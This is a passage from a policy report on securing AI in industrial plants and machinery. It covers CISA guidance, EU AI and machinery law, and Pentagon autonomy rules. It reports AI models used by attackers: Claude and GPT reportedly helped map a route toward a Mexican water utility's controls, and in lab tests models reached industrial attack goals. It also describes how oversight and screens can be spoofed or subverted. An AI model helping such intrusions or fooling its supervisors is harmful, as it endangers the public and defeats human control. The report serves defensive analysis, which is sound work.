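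| 2 | Screens and supervisory software for one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Systems that serve the whole site | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve business processes, and other AI looks for threats in plant and office data |

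Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Such a model might use a pump's temperature and vibration readings to estimate the chance that the pump will soon fail. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This separates them from the machinery, but an operator who follows bad advice from an office computer can still cause an accident.

In the guidance's table of risks, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

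This is strong advice but not a ban, because "almost certainly" allows exceptions, though the agencies don't give any. It's also unclear whether "AI such as" language models includes the small predictive models at level 1. Helping to maintain a safe state sounds very much like making a safety decision, so a manager who wanted to put a model in a safety controller could cite that entry in the table. The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more useful here because it is based on whether the AI can make the safety system's decisions, whatever kind of model it is.

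### What the agencies ask of operators

Before installing AI, a company should check whether an established technology would do the job. Comiter's 2019 suitability test calls for much the same check. In a firmer summary, the NSA (2025) tells companies to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies advise companies that use AI in industrial control systems to limit how far it actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They are particularly wary of AI that acts directly on a process, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If the AI changes the control program, they suggest setting points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state. They don't specify how much control is too much, so two plants could follow the same advice and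 end up with very different systems.

The guidance calls for data to flow out of the plant network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This is its most convincing demand because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or an operator's attention. An intruder who takes over an AI system in the office network gains no new route to the plant's valves, and an inspector can confirm this by checking the wiring.

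The company should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. A threshold might be a minimum accuracy or a limit on some safety measure. Operators have to write this fallback into their safety procedures and their plans for responding to cyberattacks.

Suppliers have duties too, but only if customers insist on them in contracts. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Buyers should ask where the AI is, where its models run, and whether the device can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud. The supplier should tell customers if it finds the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The operator, not the supplier, should control the conditions for switching AI features on and off. A large oil company can probably negotiate these terms, but a small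 town's water department has much less bargaining power, which is a good argument for making disclosure and an off switch compulsory.

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures so it can cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. A model can also miss a failure, and someone could cause this by tampering with its data. If the generator supplies a hospital, missing a failure is more serious than replacing equipment too early.

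The example requires false alarms to be rare, which is hard to achieve when failures are rare too. Suppose a company has 100 generators that each fail once in five years, and a model assesses every generator once a month. Each year, 20 of the 1,200 assessments will come shortly before a failure. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of the other cases will produce 18 correct alarms and 59 false ones. Staff who find that three alarms in four are false may ignore a correct one. CISA and its partners recognise this problem and tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

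They also acknowledge that current international standards for AI are broadly designed for office IT. The standards they list come from ETSI and include its 2025 baseline for AI security. An office can usually restart a server to install an update, but a refinery may run for years between shutdowns. Until there are AI standards for plants, operators have to combine general AI standards with IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 and decide for themselves what to do when these conflict.

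### The guidance at a waterworks

The imaginary waterworks shows how the demands work together. A conventional controller applies the model's chlorine dose if it is within a fixed range, and an operator approves any dose outside that range.

The demand that data only leave the plant network means that a model outside it can't send its recommendations back in. An operator would have to read each recommendation on one computer and enter it on another. With a new dose every 15 minutes, that is 96 entries a day, and the operator would soon be copying numbers without thinking about them. Alternatively, the model could run inside the plant network and send its recommendations straight to the controller. The operator would then have to consider only those outside the fixed range, or about two a day if one in 50 falls outside it. For this plant, running the model inside the network is probably better,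 as long as the model has no internet connection and can't change the range.

The waterworks also needs a threshold for switching the AI off. Suppose the target is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and an intruder makes the chlorine sensor read 0.3 too high. The AI reduces the dose until the sensor reads 1, but the water contains only 0.7. A threshold based on this sensor would not trigger. A second sensor with separate wiring would read 0.7, and the plant could switch off the AI whenever the two readings differ by more than 0.2.

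The guidance is right to require a non-AI fallback, but the conventional controller also corrects itself using a chlorine sensor. If it relies on the same false readings as the AI, it will repeat the AI's mistake. The fallback should therefore dose according to water flow alone until someone has tested the water by hand.

The waterworks should test switching the AI off before accepting the system from the supplier. Staff could disconnect it on a day when the river's water quality is changing quickly and see whether the chlorine stays within its limits. If it doesn't, the plant depends on the AI and has no safe fallback.

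### Attacks on industrial plants in 2026

The agencies predicted that attackers would use AI more often against industrial systems. In 2026 there is good evidence that they have, but so far it is separate from the evidence of physical damage.

On 19 August, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 controllers, which run machinery in industries such as water, energy and food. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers used AI to help write the scripts they used to break into the controllers and work inside them. The agencies believe the purpose was probably long-term reconnaissance for later attacks. These are AI-assisted attacks rather than attacks on AI, because the controllers follow ordinary programs and contain no learned model.

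The clearest case of AI use is an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos, the security company that analysed Triton, found evidence that the intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude identified a system linked to the utility's control equipment as a potentially critical target and looked for a way to reach it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the control systems. It concluded that the models sped up known methods but did not invent new ones.

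Other attacks did have physical effects. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that within about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, which can endanger health by letting dirty water seep into the pipes. An attack also shut down a gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

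| Target | Evidence that attackers used AI | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers | US agencies report it | Apparently preparation for later attacks |
| Mexican water utility | Dragos found evidence of it | None, as the intruder did not reach the control systems |
| Water utilities in at least seven US states | None made public | Flooding and loss of pressure |
| Gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom | None made public | Four days offline |

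The attackers' identity is uncertain too. Infosecurity Magazine describes those behind the American water attacks as suspected Iranian state-backed hackers, and says the attacks are probably linked to earlier US warnings about Iranian activity. The public evidence doesn't support combining these reports into a claim that Iran used AI to flood American towns.

The August advisory advised operators to take fairly ordinary precautions: keep controllers off the internet, separate plant and office networks, install security updates, and require more than a password for remote access. It also warned that a contractor may have set up remote access that the plant's owner doesn't know about. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told the magazine that the main lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. His company sells products for this purpose, but the advice is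 sound because a controller that nobody can reach from the internet is much harder to attack, with or without AI.

### The Booz Allen test

On 6 October 2026 the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published a study of how quickly AI could attack an industrial plant. The study used an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, supervisory software, a motor and a robotic arm. The laboratory's network had separate office, intermediate and production zones.

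AI did not control the plant, so the test measured what AI can do for an attacker. It provides no evidence about how easily someone could fool a learned controller.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that Booz Allen used two advanced models that it did not name. Staff told the models which parts of the network to work on and gave them general directions, but no source code or technical documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting a weakness or moving any equipment.

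The models reached all eight goals the company had set. In one run they went from breaching the outer defences to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another they found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. It's unclear whether the 16 minutes include the time people took to approve each step. At Petro Rabigh, staff only had to acknowledge alarms from the safety controllers once a day. An attacker this fast could repeat the sequence about 90 times between checks.

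The human approval in this test protected the laboratory. It isn't evidence that human supervision can protect a factory, because a real attacker would leave out the approval step.

Firewalls, barriers between networks and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a motor wouldn't start remotely because it was set to local control, much as the key on a Triconex controller can block new programs. The models often found another way. Help Net Security notes that they relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models differed mainly in speed, since the same work would usually take several specialists days.

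A single gateway in the laboratory already had open, trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the models had identified, so anyone who took over the gateway could reach all of them. An AI system with permanent access to a plant's controllers would be the same kind of target, which is why the agencies want data to flow out without a connection back in.

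There are reasons to be careful with the results. Booz Allen sells industrial security services, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. The company also chose both the target and the goals. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that nobody has independently repeated the experiment and that outsiders don't know which models it used. Eight successes are also a small sample. Even if the goals had been chosen at random from possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69% at 95% confidence.

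A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some support to the general conclusion. AISI built a well-protected imitation of a company's office network and gave models the goal of taking control of its research section. Two of OpenAI's newest models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The faster of the two took a median of 15.4 hours.

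Fifteen hours is nearly 60 times as long as Booz Allen's fastest reported break-in, which took 16 minutes, but the tests differed too much to compare directly. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an accidental network fault gave the models an easier start than intended, and no security staff were watching the network. A security team would have a realistic chance of noticing an intruder in 15 hours, but very little chance in 16 minutes.

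The structure of a network can provide some of that time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in networks with weak internal barriers, while the same intrusions were slower and easier to manage in well-designed networks. This evidence comes from experience rather than an experiment, but it agrees with what happened in the laboratory.

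The security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests of ten AI models on simulated water and power systems, and the three best commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos gave the models information about the targets and did not show that the models could carry out the attacks by themselves.

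### When the screens are false

In Booz Allen's test, a model took over a control-room display and noted that it could show operators false measurements. Eurasia Review stresses that the model inferred this capability and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived. The Stuxnet worm had shown years earlier that such deception can work.

The Stuxnet worm targeted Siemens controllers at the Natanz plant, where centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that even small disturbances can wreck them. Ralph Langner, a German industrial security specialist, found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. A later version changed their speed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly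 9,000 centrifuges.

The operators were already looking at their screens, so watching them more closely would not have helped. Langner thought that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the later attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because hundreds of machines were slowing down and speeding up again. The sound was harder for attackers to manipulate than the control room systems. CISA and its partners similarly list human senses among the "alternative sensors" that staff should learn to use when checking an AI's output.

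Attackers may also target human supervision. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) analysed supervision as if it were a computer application, tracing the information that flows between the AI, its supervisors, their software and their managers. Several of the researchers work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, one of the nine agencies behind the guidance. The team argues that supervision gives attackers new points of entry. For example, supervisors need the power to intervene, so an intruder who takes over their computers may gain that power.

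They build on earlier work that identified four conditions for effective supervision. The table applies these conditions to a plant, with examples of what an attacker might do and what could help.

| Condition | Possible attack | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor knows what is happening | Falsify the readings on the screens | Gauges with no connection to the network |
| The supervisor can change what happens | Block the stop command | A stop switch with its own wiring, and valves that people can turn by hand |
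| The supervisor is in control of their own actions | Threaten the supervisor | A second person at another site who can also stop the plant |
| The supervisor wants to do the job properly | Bribe an employee, or get an accomplice hired | Two people to approve dangerous changes |

Ditz and colleagues provide a systematic way to look for weaknesses but don't measure how often such attacks succeed. Their most useful lesson for a plant is that these conditions can fail separately. A company might spend heavily on better screens and still have a stop button that works only through the network an intruder controls.

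Independent gauges are the most direct answer to false screens. They can be very simple, such as a dial on a pressure vessel or a scale under a chlorine drum. Suppose the waterworks treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and its screens show a dose of 2 grams per cubic metre. It should use

500 × 2 = 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour,

or 8 kilograms in an eight-hour shift. If the drum is only 5 kilograms lighter at the end of the shift, the average dose was 1.25 grams, whatever the screens showed. An intruder can't change the weight of the drum. The flow figure also has to come from an independent meter, because an attacker could otherwise make the numbers agree by falsifying the flow.

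Such checks must be frequent enough to prevent harm. If treated water spends at least six hours in a tank before it reaches the first house, and staff need 15 minutes to test it and 30 minutes to close the outlet, they must test it at least every 5 hours and 15 minutes, so one test per shift would not be enough. If a vessel can reach a dangerous pressure in five minutes, routine human checks will be too slow, and the plant needs a relief valve or another independent safety layer.

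Software can help expose replayed readings. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed that a controller should add small random changes to its commands and check whether the sensors respond. In the waterworks, raising the dose by 0.1 grams per cubic metre for a while should produce a slight rise in the chlorine reading downstream, which a recording from last week won't show. The method makes control slightly less smooth. It can also fail against an attacker who sees the changes and calculates a convincing response, a weakness that a gauge beyond the attacker's reach doesn't have.

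Staff also need a rule for when a gauge and a screen disagree. The safest is to act on the more dangerous reading until someone finds the fault. But this lets an attacker stop the plant by putting an alarming number on a screen, and a stuck gauge would have the same effect. At the waterworks, a quick chemical test can show which reading is right before anyone cuts off the town's water. A plant without such a test may need a third gauge.

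Once staff know the screens are showing false readings, they may have to run the plant by hand. In December 2015 attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian companies. The companies restored power within hours by sending technicians to operate switches at the substations. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

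CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may gradually lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would undermine the fallback that the guidance demands. Supervisors may miss a problem because of lapses in vigilance or automation bias, but even those who notice it may lack the skill to take over.

The remedy is for operators to practice running the plant without AI. A waterworks could do this for one shift a month, with the control-room screens also off and extra staff on hand, and record how well it keeps the chlorine within limits. This costs money, and mistakes during a drill could cause harm. A refinery is dangerous to restart, so its operators would do better to rehearse on a simulator. If a process is too fast or unstable to control by hand, the drill should be a safe shutdown. An inspector could learn a lot by picking the day without warning and covering the screens.

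## European rules for AI in machinery

European product law covers the whole machine and combines security standards, implementation mandates and human supervision. A company that wants to sell a driverless forklift in the European Union must make it secure, build in certain protections and give a human supervisor the means to stop it. The product must also undergo a conformity assessment before the sale, to check that it meets the legal requirements. The maker does this itself for many machines, but for others it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has designated for the work.

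The laws that matter most for the forklift are the AI Act of 2024, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. In July 2026 the EU changed how the first two interact.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or border control, or AI in products. A model in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law for that product requires an outside assessment.

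Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Security means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list is more explicit than the list of threats to cars in UN Regulation 155, which leaves out altered road signs.

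However, Article 15 sets no minimum level of resistance to attacks, and an assessor could not demand complete resistance, because no useful image model has it. The article is realistic in requiring makers to detect and respond to attacks as well as prevent them, but makers must still argue with assessors about how much protection is enough.

Article 14 covers human supervision. The maker must design the system so that a supervisor can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

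- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organisation using the system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

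Article 14 also requires a two-person check, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Leaving machinery out is sensible for emergency stops, which should never require a second person's approval, but a similar rule could be useful before someone switches off a safety device.

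### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, but not weapons or ordinary cars.

One requirement concerns corruption, meaning unwanted changes to software or data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a danger. The maker must identify the software and data on which the machine's safety depends and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software. A fleet of forklifts that shared one administrator password, like Yarbo's mowers, would be very unlikely to comply.

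Control systems must also, where appropriate, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to danger. Such attempts could include a printed pattern that hides a person from the forklift's camera, since researchers have published so many attacks of this kind that a maker can't easily call them unforeseeable. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to danger either. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.

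None of these rules explicitly requires an independent safety layer, but a forklift with a learned detector probably could not satisfy the rule on logic errors without one. The Machinery Regulation also allows for the limits of the state of the art. If nobody yet knows how to meet an aim fully, the maker must come as close as possible. Without this allowance, the regulation might exclude learned detectors altogether, but a maker could also use the allowance to excuse a weak detector.

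The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and that the data remain available for a year. Such records could help investigators tell an attack from a malfunction. But the Regulation provides for them only so that the maker can prove to an authority, on request, that the machine complies, and it gives an injured worker no right to see them.

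### The supervisor of a driverless forklift

Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor the machine remotely without watching it all the time. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and an alert if something dangerous or unforeseen happens. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

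The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor's computer is a target for attackers, and this limit means that an intruder who takes it over gets no steering control to drive a forklift at someone. Starting a forklift at the wrong moment could still hurt a person beside it, so the function may work only while the protective devices are operational.

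However, the wording allows all three actions, including the remote stop, only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, either directly or on a screen. Read literally, this means an attacker who cuts the camera link also disables the remote stop. The sensible design is for the forklift to stop by itself when it loses the link.

A supervisor can't react fast enough to replace the pedestrian detector. In the studies of drivers, takeover took 2.7 seconds on average, and a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 5.4 metres in that time. Someone responsible for a dozen forklifts would probably take longer. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fits the evidence on vigilance, but the regulation's requirements for the supervisory function don't limit how many machines one person may supervise.

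### Who checks the detector

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires outside assessment for six categories of product. Two of these involve machine learning. One is safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour", and the other is machines with built-in systems that behave this way. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system.

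The definitions in the Machinery Regulation don't explain "self-evolving". A detector that keeps retraining itself on pictures from the warehouse clearly qualifies. But a company may train the detector once and freeze it, so that it changes only when the maker sends an update. If a frozen detector does not count as self-evolving, the detector's classification depends on whether the maker sells it frozen or still learning.

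| Detector | Sold separately | Built in by the forklift's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Outside assessment | Outside assessment of the learning system |
| Frozen before sale | Outside assessment, unless the maker follows official standards that cover every relevant requirement | Apparently none required |

The frozen detector in the bottom right-hand cell is the most worrying case. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, so this detector might avoid the AI-specific requirements as well as the notified body. Yet a printed pattern can fool a frozen model just as it can fool one that keeps learning. Freezing stops attackers from poisoning the model through what it sees in the warehouse, but they could still have poisoned it before sale. The EU should state clearly that a learned model relied on to detect people needs outside assessment,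 whether or not it keeps learning.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. It changed when and how Articles 14 and 15 take effect, but not their wording.

The start date for the high-risk duties moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

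The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, quality control and the like does not count. But AI whose failure would endanger people remains a safety component whatever its purpose, which limits the effect of the change. The forklift's pedestrian detector counts, and so does the model that steers the forklift if a steering error could injure someone. A model that only picks the fastest route probably doesn't, as long as other systems keep every route safe.

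The biggest change for machinery is that the Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the EU's product laws. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the AI requirements are meant to be added to the product laws themselves.

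The European Commission must therefore write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. These acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

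Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for adopting the acts. The text in the Official Journal is stricter and requires the acts to apply by that date. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. To allow for the extension, the Commission would have to finish the acts by about 2 April 2028. Manufacturers would need the text much sooner to redesign their machines and book an assessment.

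### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a network or another device, including nearly every driverless forklift. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, the Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This applies to products already in use. From December 2027, a new product must also have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, be secure in its default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties address the kind of weakness that exposed whole fleets of Yarbo mowers and Unitree robots.

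They are less suited to a detector that misreads a printed pattern, because there may be no patch. The Omnibus repeats in the AI Act an existing link to the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the security part of Article 15, but only to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part. This shortcut does not apply directly to machinery now that machinery is in Section B. The delegated acts could copy it. If they do, assessors should insist that the declaration covers poisoning and adversarial examples, not just passwords and updates.

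### Harmonised standards

All these laws set broad aims and rely on harmonised standards for the technical details. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies that follow ETSI's baseline for AI security or ISO 10218 for industrial robots get this benefit only if the Official Journal lists the version used.

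The standards for AI are late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the delay is one reason the high-risk duties were postponed. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation were available yet.

Until such standards exist, makers of machinery with high-risk AI may use the AI Act's harmonised standards, but those have been delayed too. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. In the meantime, a notified body has to judge for itself whether a learned detector is safe enough, and two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same machine.

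### One forklift, three dates

Suppose that a company sells a driverless forklift with a built-in pedestrian detector that keeps learning in use. Its duties change as follows.

| Date | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's high-risk requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | In force, with outside assessment of the detector | Reporting only | None |
| January 2028 | The same | In full | None, unless the delegated acts start early |
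| September 2028 | The same, plus the new AI requirements | In full | Apply through the Machinery Regulation |

In February 2027 the maker must protect the forklift's software, keep its control system safe under foreseeable attack and provide the supervisory function. A notified body must assess the detector. It can ask about printed patterns under the rule on malicious attempts, but no rule specifies which attacks to try or how many the detector must resist. If attackers exploit a flaw in the forklift's software, the maker must report it. Forklifts that the maker first supplied under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale, and some older certificates remain valid until they expire.

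By January 2028 the first of the postponed AI Act dates has passed, but it applies to stand-alone systems, not forklifts. The Cyber Resilience Act matters more here, because every forklift the maker sells from 11 December 2027 must comply with it, even if the design is several years old. A default password shared by the whole fleet would now break two laws.

In September 2028 the maker should also have to meet requirements that correspond to Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act. It would have to address poisoning and adversarial examples specifically, design the forklift so that a supervisor can understand and override it, monitor the detector after sale, and report serious incidents. These duties depend on the Commission finishing the delegated acts on time. If the acts are late, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly in their place, because machinery is now in Section B.

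The rules for older designs are also unsettled. Under the AI Act, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delegated acts will have to settle whether a similar exemption applies to forklifts. Copying the rule without changes would be a bad idea, because a maker that discovered a weakness in its detector might put off a redesign to keep the exemption. Security improvements, at least, should not end a company's exemption.

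The maker can avoid much of this uncertainty through design. The learned detector could be used only to slow the forklift earlier, while a certified laser scanner stops it whenever anyone is too close, even if the detector fails. But a typical scanner covers a flat area near the floor, so it may miss someone leaning into the path of a raised load. The maker would have to deal with that danger separately.

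### The case for the change and the case against

The main argument for moving machinery is that a company should not have to prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP explains that without the move, a manufacturer could have faced one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The Council supported the sectoral approach in March 2026. The Parliament wanted to go further and, according to Cuatrecasas, proposed moving all the product laws in Section A to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery.

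The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because even before the Omnibus the AI Act let companies manage AI risks within their existing risk and quality management. Makers of Section A products can also already have the AI requirements checked as part of their usual product assessment. Still, one set of requirements in one law is easier to follow, particularly for a small manufacturer.

The case for delay is stronger because, without standards or enough designated assessors, the original dates would have produced expensive paperwork of uncertain value. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only after confirming that standards and other support were ready. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they don't guarantee that the standards will be ready.

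The delay gives makers an extra year to sell machines without meeting the AI-specific requirements. In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules, although their joint opinion came before the Council's proposal on machinery. KAN, a German occupational safety body, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, but does not name its opponents. EUROGIP cautions that although the EU's stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

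The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members passed the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote doesn't measure support for the machinery change alone, because the package also covered unrelated matters such as a ban on AI that creates intimate images without consent.

A year's delay can affect safety for much longer than a year. If the forklift's maker sells 2,000 forklifts a year and each works for ten years, those sold during the extra year will be in use for a total of

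2,000 × 10 = 20,000 forklift-years.

Machines sold during the delay will still be subject to the Machinery Regulation and, in its last eight months, to the full Cyber Resilience Act. But no one will have been required to check their detectors against the attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act, and a weak detector is harder to correct after sale than to reject beforehand.

The move also affects the companies that use the machines. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, so a warehouse will have no duty under the AI Act to give the forklift's supervisor proper training and authority. The forklift's maker can install a stop control but does not control whether the supervisor is told when to press it. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train their staff and protect them from dangerous equipment, but it was not written with learned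 models in mind.

The EU could have had a single assessment without risking a gap by keeping machinery in Section A until the delegated acts applied, then moving it to Section B. If the Commission had missed its deadline, manufacturers would have faced some duplication for a few months, but the requirements on poisoning, adversarial examples and human supervision would still have applied.

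## Human judgment in autonomous and nuclear weapons

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act covers military weapons, and armed forces largely write their own rules on how much a weapon may do by itself. The best-known rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers guided weapons and armed vehicles, but not mines or cyber weapons.

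President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, with yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June and thinks it could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed in early September, but as of late November 2026 no update appears to be public, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

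### Why human judgment is not a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definitions allow weapons that attack without a human approving each attack. Many people take the requirement to mean that a "human in the loop" must give that approval, but the directive doesn't use that phrase.

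| Type of weapon | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Which target, or which particular group of targets, the weapon may attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | When to switch the weapon on, and whether to stop an attack it has begun |
| Autonomous without supervision | When and where to switch the weapon on |

Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a valley for an hour and destroy any enemy radar that switches on. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the commander has still used judgment in choosing the valley, the hour and the kind of target. The Pentagon could find that level of judgment appropriate.

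CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation, notes that the wording has not changed since 2012 and has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. The flexibility is useful because a ship defending itself against missiles needs faster decisions than an aircraft looking for tanks near a village. But "appropriate" is no easier for an inspector to measure than the "acceptable limits" in some AI security guidance. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Tan would update the Pentagon's definitions but keep their basic approach.

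Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle was also not allowed to start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator, such as through jamming. The 2023 text has no such sentence. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous, so it would normally need senior approval, but the old rule was clearer and a tester could check compliance by cutting the link.

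### Testing, tampering and senior review

The directive has much stronger requirements on hostile interference than industrial functional safety standards do. Its definition of a failure includes cyberattacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, decoys and spoofing, as well as ordinary malfunctions and human error. Testers must therefore check whether a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" (enemies who change their methods in response). Testing must include repeated cyberattacks, and software changes after the main operational tests require further testing.

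Weapons need protection against tampering, and those that use AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

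The Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. That is reasonable, because a weapon that never fired would make no unintended attacks but would have no use. These requirements do not set an acceptable level, so the officials who approve a weapon decide how much risk to accept.

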